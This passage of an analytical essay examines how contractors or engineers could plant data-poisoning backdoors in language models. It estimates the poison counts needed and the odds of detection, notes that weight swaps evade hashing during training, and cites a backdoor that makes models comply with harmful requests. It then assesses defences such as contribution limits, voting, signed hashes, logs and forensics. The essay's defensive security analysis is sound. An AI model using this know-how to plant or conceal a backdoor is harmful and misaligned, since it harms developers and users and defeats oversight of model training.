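Only the number of poison examples is based on experiments. In several tests on instruction data, 50 to 100 were enough to plant a backdoor, though the models were small or old and the datasets had at most 100,000 examples. The other figures are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

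The contractor finishes in three days with the most favourable values in the table for N, p, u and d, and in a century with the least favourable. This range is too wide to show whether the attack is practical, but a company could narrow it considerably by using its own review and usage rates.

The 50 days are also only an average, because which examples survive review depends partly on luck. A contractor who wrote 1,000 examples would end up with fewer than 100 surviving ones nearly half the time. Writing about 1,200, which takes 60 days, would raise the chance of success to about 97%, if reviewers judge each example independently.

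A contractor whose work fails review half the time probably wouldn't go unnoticed. The failure rate alone might get them fired, and rejected examples that share an odd phrase could reveal the whole attack. If each rejection had only a 1% chance of making somebody look more closely, the chance that nobody had looked after 500 rejections would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Clean-label poison should pass review more easily, but the contractor would probably need more of it.

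Identity checks can help, but KnowBe4's missed the North Korean engineer it hired. Identity checks also do nothing about a contractor who gives a real name and later accepts a bribe or develops a grudge.

The formula does not work for attacks that depend on the poisoning rate, because honest contractors keep adding data too. Rando and Tramèr had to corrupt about 5% of preference ratings before the final model reliably gave harmful answers. If 100 people contribute equally to a set of ratings, each supplies 1% of it however long the project lasts, so reaching 5% would take five people falsifying every rating they submit.

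### Easier ways to do harm

The best reason to think that insiders will seldom plant triggers is probably that those with wide access may not need to. An engineer could delete files, crash training runs, copy the model's weights or rewrite a chatbot's instructions, and see the result the same day. Poisoned data might fail review, go unused or produce a backdoor that rarely works.

The objection seems right for insiders who want revenge, and the sabotage cases support it. About 90% of the insiders in the CERT study had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired, and most used that access, or what they had learned from it, in simple ways.

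Deleting files doesn't give an insider secret, lasting influence over what a model does, and users noticed Grok's altered instructions within hours. The serious alternative to planting a backdoor through training data is to tamper with the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne give most such tampering a lower priority because they think it is easy to detect. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise sharply increases the model's errors, which developers would see when they compared it with saved copies.

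Those are ways to break a model, but somebody planting a backdoor would make a few careful changes. Microsoft's Lazarus attack needed fewer than ten neurons. Comparing cryptographic hashes would reveal any change to a finished model. During training, however, the weights change constantly, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that there is no stable hash to compare them with. They also worry that an insider could train a poisoned copy separately and swap it in.

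The objection therefore still largely holds for an engineer who can access the weights, even if the aim is a backdoor. Swapping in a prepared copy of the weights has a big advantage over poisoning the data, because the engineer can test the backdoor first. Someone who poisons a dataset has to wait for the company to train on it, without knowing whether the backdoor will work.

Before anyone notices the backdoor, it is very plausible that poisoned data is harder to trace than the sabotage in known cases. Logs helped to catch most of the known saboteurs. The most useful were records of remote access, followed by records of people opening or changing files. More than half of the saboteurs no longer had permission to use the system, so their presence alone was suspicious. But a contractor who submits a poisoned example through the usual form leaves the same record as one who submits an honest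 example.

Finding the trigger may shift the advantage from the insider to investigators, because the poisoned examples are still in the dataset. If the company recorded who wrote each example, searching for the trigger could lead to the insider's account. The search would miss poisoned examples that don't mention the trigger, and even a successful search may not prove intent if the examples are accurate and look like ordinary work.

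The other reply is that many people in the data pipeline have access only to the data. A person who writes sample answers at home can't crash a training run or copy the weights, so the argument that insiders have easier options doesn't apply to them. Contractors, consultants and subcontractors made up only about a tenth of the saboteurs in the sabotage study, but it covered a period before this kind of work existed, so it can't show how dangerous these people are.

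An easier way for contractors to do harm is to work badly. The labellers in Grosse and colleagues' survey reportedly stalled or spoiled their work, and a resentful contractor seems most likely to do the same. It takes no knowledge of how models learn, and the contractor can pass it off as carelessness.

The remaining case is a contractor who takes the job to plant a trigger, most likely for a government. But an intelligence service that can place somebody in a company would presumably rather place an engineer, who could do much more. North Korean workers have already obtained engineering jobs under false names. Infiltration by contractors adds most to the danger if companies vet contractors much less carefully than they vet engineers.

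## Safeguards for the people and data in a training pipeline

Tan and colleagues tested a backdoor in which about 50 one-word agreements teach a model to comply with harmful requests. If a contractor tried to plant this backdoor, each poison example would have to pass through the contractor's account, a review, a merged dataset, storage and the start of a training run before it could affect a model. A company can put a control at each of these points, and most of the available controls come from ordinary software security.

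### From the contractor's screen to the dataset

Identity checks come before the contractor writes anything. They catch some false names and help other controls work. Without them, one person could open five accounts and contribute five times the limit set for each person.

That limit should be a fixed number of examples rather than a share of the dataset, because the number of poison examples needed hardly rose with dataset size in several experiments on instruction data. A limit of 1% allows 100 examples in a dataset of 10,000 and 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000, and either is more than enough for this attack. With a limit of 20 examples, the attacker would need to control three accounts, but the company would need to hire and vet 500 people to write 10,000 examples. Halving the limit doubles both the number of accounts the attacker needs and the number of people the company must hire.

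Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit each example's influence. It adds noise during training so that no single example can change the result much. The taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues, published by NIST (2025), mentions it as a defence against poisoning that may reduce accuracy. In its strictest form, it guarantees that

chance of a backdoor with k poison examples ≤ e^(k × ε) × chance without them

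where a smaller ε means more noise. Suppose an unpoisoned model has a one-in-a-million chance of having this particular backdoor. With ε at 0.1, 50 poison examples can multiply that chance by at most about 150, which still leaves it tiny. With ε at 1, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee is useless. NIST notes that organisations often choose large values in practice, and that the 2020 US census used 19.61.

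The next control is to have people do the same work independently. If a second contractor answers the same harmful request without seeing the first answer, they will probably refuse, and the disagreement will expose the poison example. Clean-label poison would pass this check because both contractors would agree on the label.

For preference ratings, a company can collect three votes on each pair of answers and keep the majority choice. If each vote has a chance w of being wrong, the majority is wrong with a chance of

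3w² − 2w³

If 5% of raters always pick the worse answer and the rest are always right, taking the majority vote of three raters on each pair lowers the share of wrong ratings from 5% to 0.7%. But honest raters make mistakes too. If they pick the worse answer a quarter of the time, the dishonest raters increase the share of wrong ratings from 25% to 28.8% with one vote per pair, and from 15.6% to 20.0% with three. Voting makes the dataset more accurate overall, but the dishonest raters do slightly more damage than with one vote, because one bad vote decides the result whenever two honest raters disagree.

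Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the data filters still catch them. A company could test its human reviewers the same way. It could then measure the share of poison that passes review instead of assuming it is half, as in the earlier estimate of 50 working days. The measurement would apply only to the kinds of poison the company thought to plant.

### Approvals, hashes and logs

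An engineer now merges the contractor's accepted work with everyone else's, and could add another 50 poison examples at this step. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise every change to a dataset or a data filter. This would stop an engineer who acts alone, provided the second person checks the change carefully. Someone asked to approve 10,000 new examples may check only the total and read a few. The storage system should also block any change that lacks the second approval, since people can skip a review that exists only as company policy, as happened with Grok's instructions.

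Once the dataset is approved, the company can compute its hash, a short code that changes whenever the data does, and the approver can sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later verify the signature and hash the data again to check whether it has changed since approval.

A match proves that the data has not changed since signing and that someone with the secret key signed it, assuming nobody has stolen the key or broken the hash method. It does not prove that the data was clean when signed, so the check will still pass if the contractor's poison example was already in the dataset.

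A hash of the dataset also doesn't cover what the training software does with the data. Tian's former colleagues allege that he changed how data was shuffled at ByteDance, which would have left the dataset's hash the same. They also say he added noise to a pretrained model, which a hash of the weights file would have revealed immediately.

A log of changes needs protection too, because an engineer who can edit the data may also be able to edit the log. Banerjee and Aarne suggest write-once storage. Another method links each entry to the one before it:

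hₙ = hash(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later hash. An administrator with full control could recalculate the whole chain, so someone outside that administrator's control should keep a copy of the latest hash.

### Removing one contributor's work

Suppose a customer finds the trigger a year later, and the company uses it to trace the poison to the contractor's account. The company can then delete everything the contractor contributed and retrain the model. Deleting by contributor also removes no-overlap poison from the same account, which deleting by trigger would miss.

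If nobody knows the trigger, investigators can start from a suspicious output and trace it back to the training data that caused it. NIST calls this poison forensics and recommends it as an extra layer for when other defences fail. Hammoudeh and Lowd's gradient method does this on small models.

The cost of retraining depends on which stage of training was poisoned. A company that saved a copy of the model before post-training can go back to it and repeat only the later stages. If the pretraining data was poisoned, the company might have to start again, which Banerjee and Aarne say would be "financially catastrophic". They would also like developers to save the model at every training step, but they acknowledge that storing the copies is a problem. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it 100,000 times would take 200,000 terabytes.

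Even after developers delete the contractor's examples, traces of the backdoor may remain in newer models trained on the poisoned model's output. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to record which model generated each synthetic example.

### Which safeguards have been tested

| Safeguard | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | They missed the North Korean engineer at KnowBe4 | How often such checks succeed |
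| Contribution limits | Bursztein recommends them after attacks on Gmail's spam filter | Whether they stop rare triggers |
| Three votes per rating | The calculation above | How often real raters disagree |
| Two-person approval | Analogy with changes to software | Whether approvers would notice poison |
| Hashes | Established cryptography, and Carlini and colleagues' checks of web images | Whether the data was clean when signed |
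| Logs | They helped to identify most insiders in the CERT sabotage study | Whether they help when the poison looks like normal work |
| Tracing poison through gradients | Hammoudeh and Lowd removed nearly all the poison | Whether it works as well on large models |

Tracing is the only safeguard in the table that researchers tested directly on poisoned text. The argument for the others relies mostly on analogy, which is strong for hashes because they work the same way on any file.

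### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, not the companies that build the largest models. It advises protecting data against insiders from the moment it arrives.

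The agencies want organisations to sign each dataset on arrival and have anyone who later revises it sign the revision. Organisations should store the revised data as a new entry in a database that, where feasible, allows only additions. Before each training run, they should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. The record of where each example came from is the most useful of these measures against the contractor, because the poison example enters through the normal route and triggers no alarm.

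The agencies also suggest requiring data vendors to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. Because this covers only known compromises, an honest vendor could sign the certification without realising that one of its contractors had planted a backdoor.

Two other parts of the guidance are poorly suited to backdoors. The NSA and its partners recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but in experiments that Souly and colleagues published later the same year, even a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The agencies also say that abrupt, dramatic changes in a model's performance are more likely to mean an attack, while gradual ones suggest that its inputs have drifted, but a dormant backdoor causes neither kind of change.

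NIST recommends access controls, data checks and provenance records against attacks aimed at a few chosen inputs. It also describes many technical defences against backdoors, but most of those it reviews were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and it considers attackers who control the training code or settings especially hard to stop. Its advice for generative models includes treating the model as an untrusted component and designing applications to limit the harm it could do. Those limits would still apply to a model backdoored by an engineer who got past every control in the pipeline.

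In January 2026, NIST was holding workshops on an upcoming Cyber AI Profile, which is meant to apply its general cybersecurity framework to AI (NIST, 2026).

### What Anthropic says about insiders

Anthropic's policy on insiders has become stricter. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the company promised controls against "basic insider risk" but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. That passage concerned theft of model weights, not data poisoning.

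Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it requires protection against insider threats and recommends that the whole industry extend this protection to cover threats from everyone up to and including the chief executive. A recommendation to the industry is weaker than a promise, and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a separate section for such recommendations.

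According to Blockchain News, the security goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap include keeping comprehensive records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for signs of insider threats. These records could help catch an engineer who edits a dataset at an odd hour, but would be less useful against the contractor. In the same roadmap, Anthropic (2026) doubts that isolated networks will be feasible within the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

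Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" as low. It also rates as low the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. A trigger backdoor could produce such misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

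Protecting weights from theft and protecting training data from poisoning are largely separate tasks. A contractor who enters training examples through a web form doesn't need access to the weights, so a company could make its weights almost impossible to steal and still train on examples the contractor has poisoned.

### Banerjee and Aarne's policy proposals

Banerjee and Aarne make four proposals to the US government. The most useful against insider threats is a programme of staged attacks on AI companies, because it could show whether the controls work. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. The firms would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose some of these advantages in each round, which would show how much protection a company needs against attackers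 with a given level of access.

One or two companies would volunteer for the first year and another two or three for the second. By the third year, the programme could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts, which is hard to reconcile with Banerjee and Aarne's claim that their proposals impose no regulatory burdens. They also admit that the test equipment may not be realistic enough, and that they don't know how to stage an attack on pretraining data.

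Their second proposal is for NIST to write voluntary security standards with three levels, based on a framework from the research organisation RAND:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | About 10 |
| 2 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | About 100 |
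| 3 | The most capable states, on top-priority operations | Near $1 billion | About 1,000 |

These levels distinguish an angry contractor from one working for a foreign government, although both may submit the same poisoned example through the same form. The government's contractor would have better help with false documents and the design of the poison. A company that meets only the first level might therefore catch the angry contractor but miss the government's.

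The remaining proposals are a centre where AI companies and security agencies share information about attacks, and three new government research programmes. The centre could help if a contractor caught at one company applied to another. It would need legal protection, because existing antitrust exemptions may not cover companies that tell each other about data poisoning. The research programmes would cover detecting tampered models, securing the systems that train them, and using untrusted models safely.

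### Costs in speed, privacy and trust

Banerjee and Aarne say that many of these controls impose "significant productivity taxes", and that this discourages companies from adopting them. Collecting three votes on every pair of answers roughly triples the cost of rating. Splitting the work on data filters between separate teams, so that no insider understands all of them, could produce worse filters. It would also leave only a few people who know the whole system, and they would then be the most dangerous insiders.

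Tracing poisoned examples to a contributor requires a record of who produced each example, kept for as long as the models remain in use. Some raters judge answers about politics, religion or sex, and these records could reveal their opinions. A company could reduce that risk by labeling each example with a code number instead of a name and having a separate team keep the list that matches codes to names, opening it only during an investigation.

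The damage to trust is harder to measure. In October 2026, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. Whatever the merits of that case, rules that stop a spy from sharing documents can also stop an employee from warning outsiders about a real danger.

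Companies need such warnings internally too. In nearly a third of the CERT study's sabotage cases, someone besides the saboteur knew something. Staff at OpenAI had warned about security, and some former employees were not surprised by the hidden recorder, according to AsiaOne. Heavy surveillance might catch more saboteurs, but it could also give some employees a grievance and make others less willing to report a colleague.
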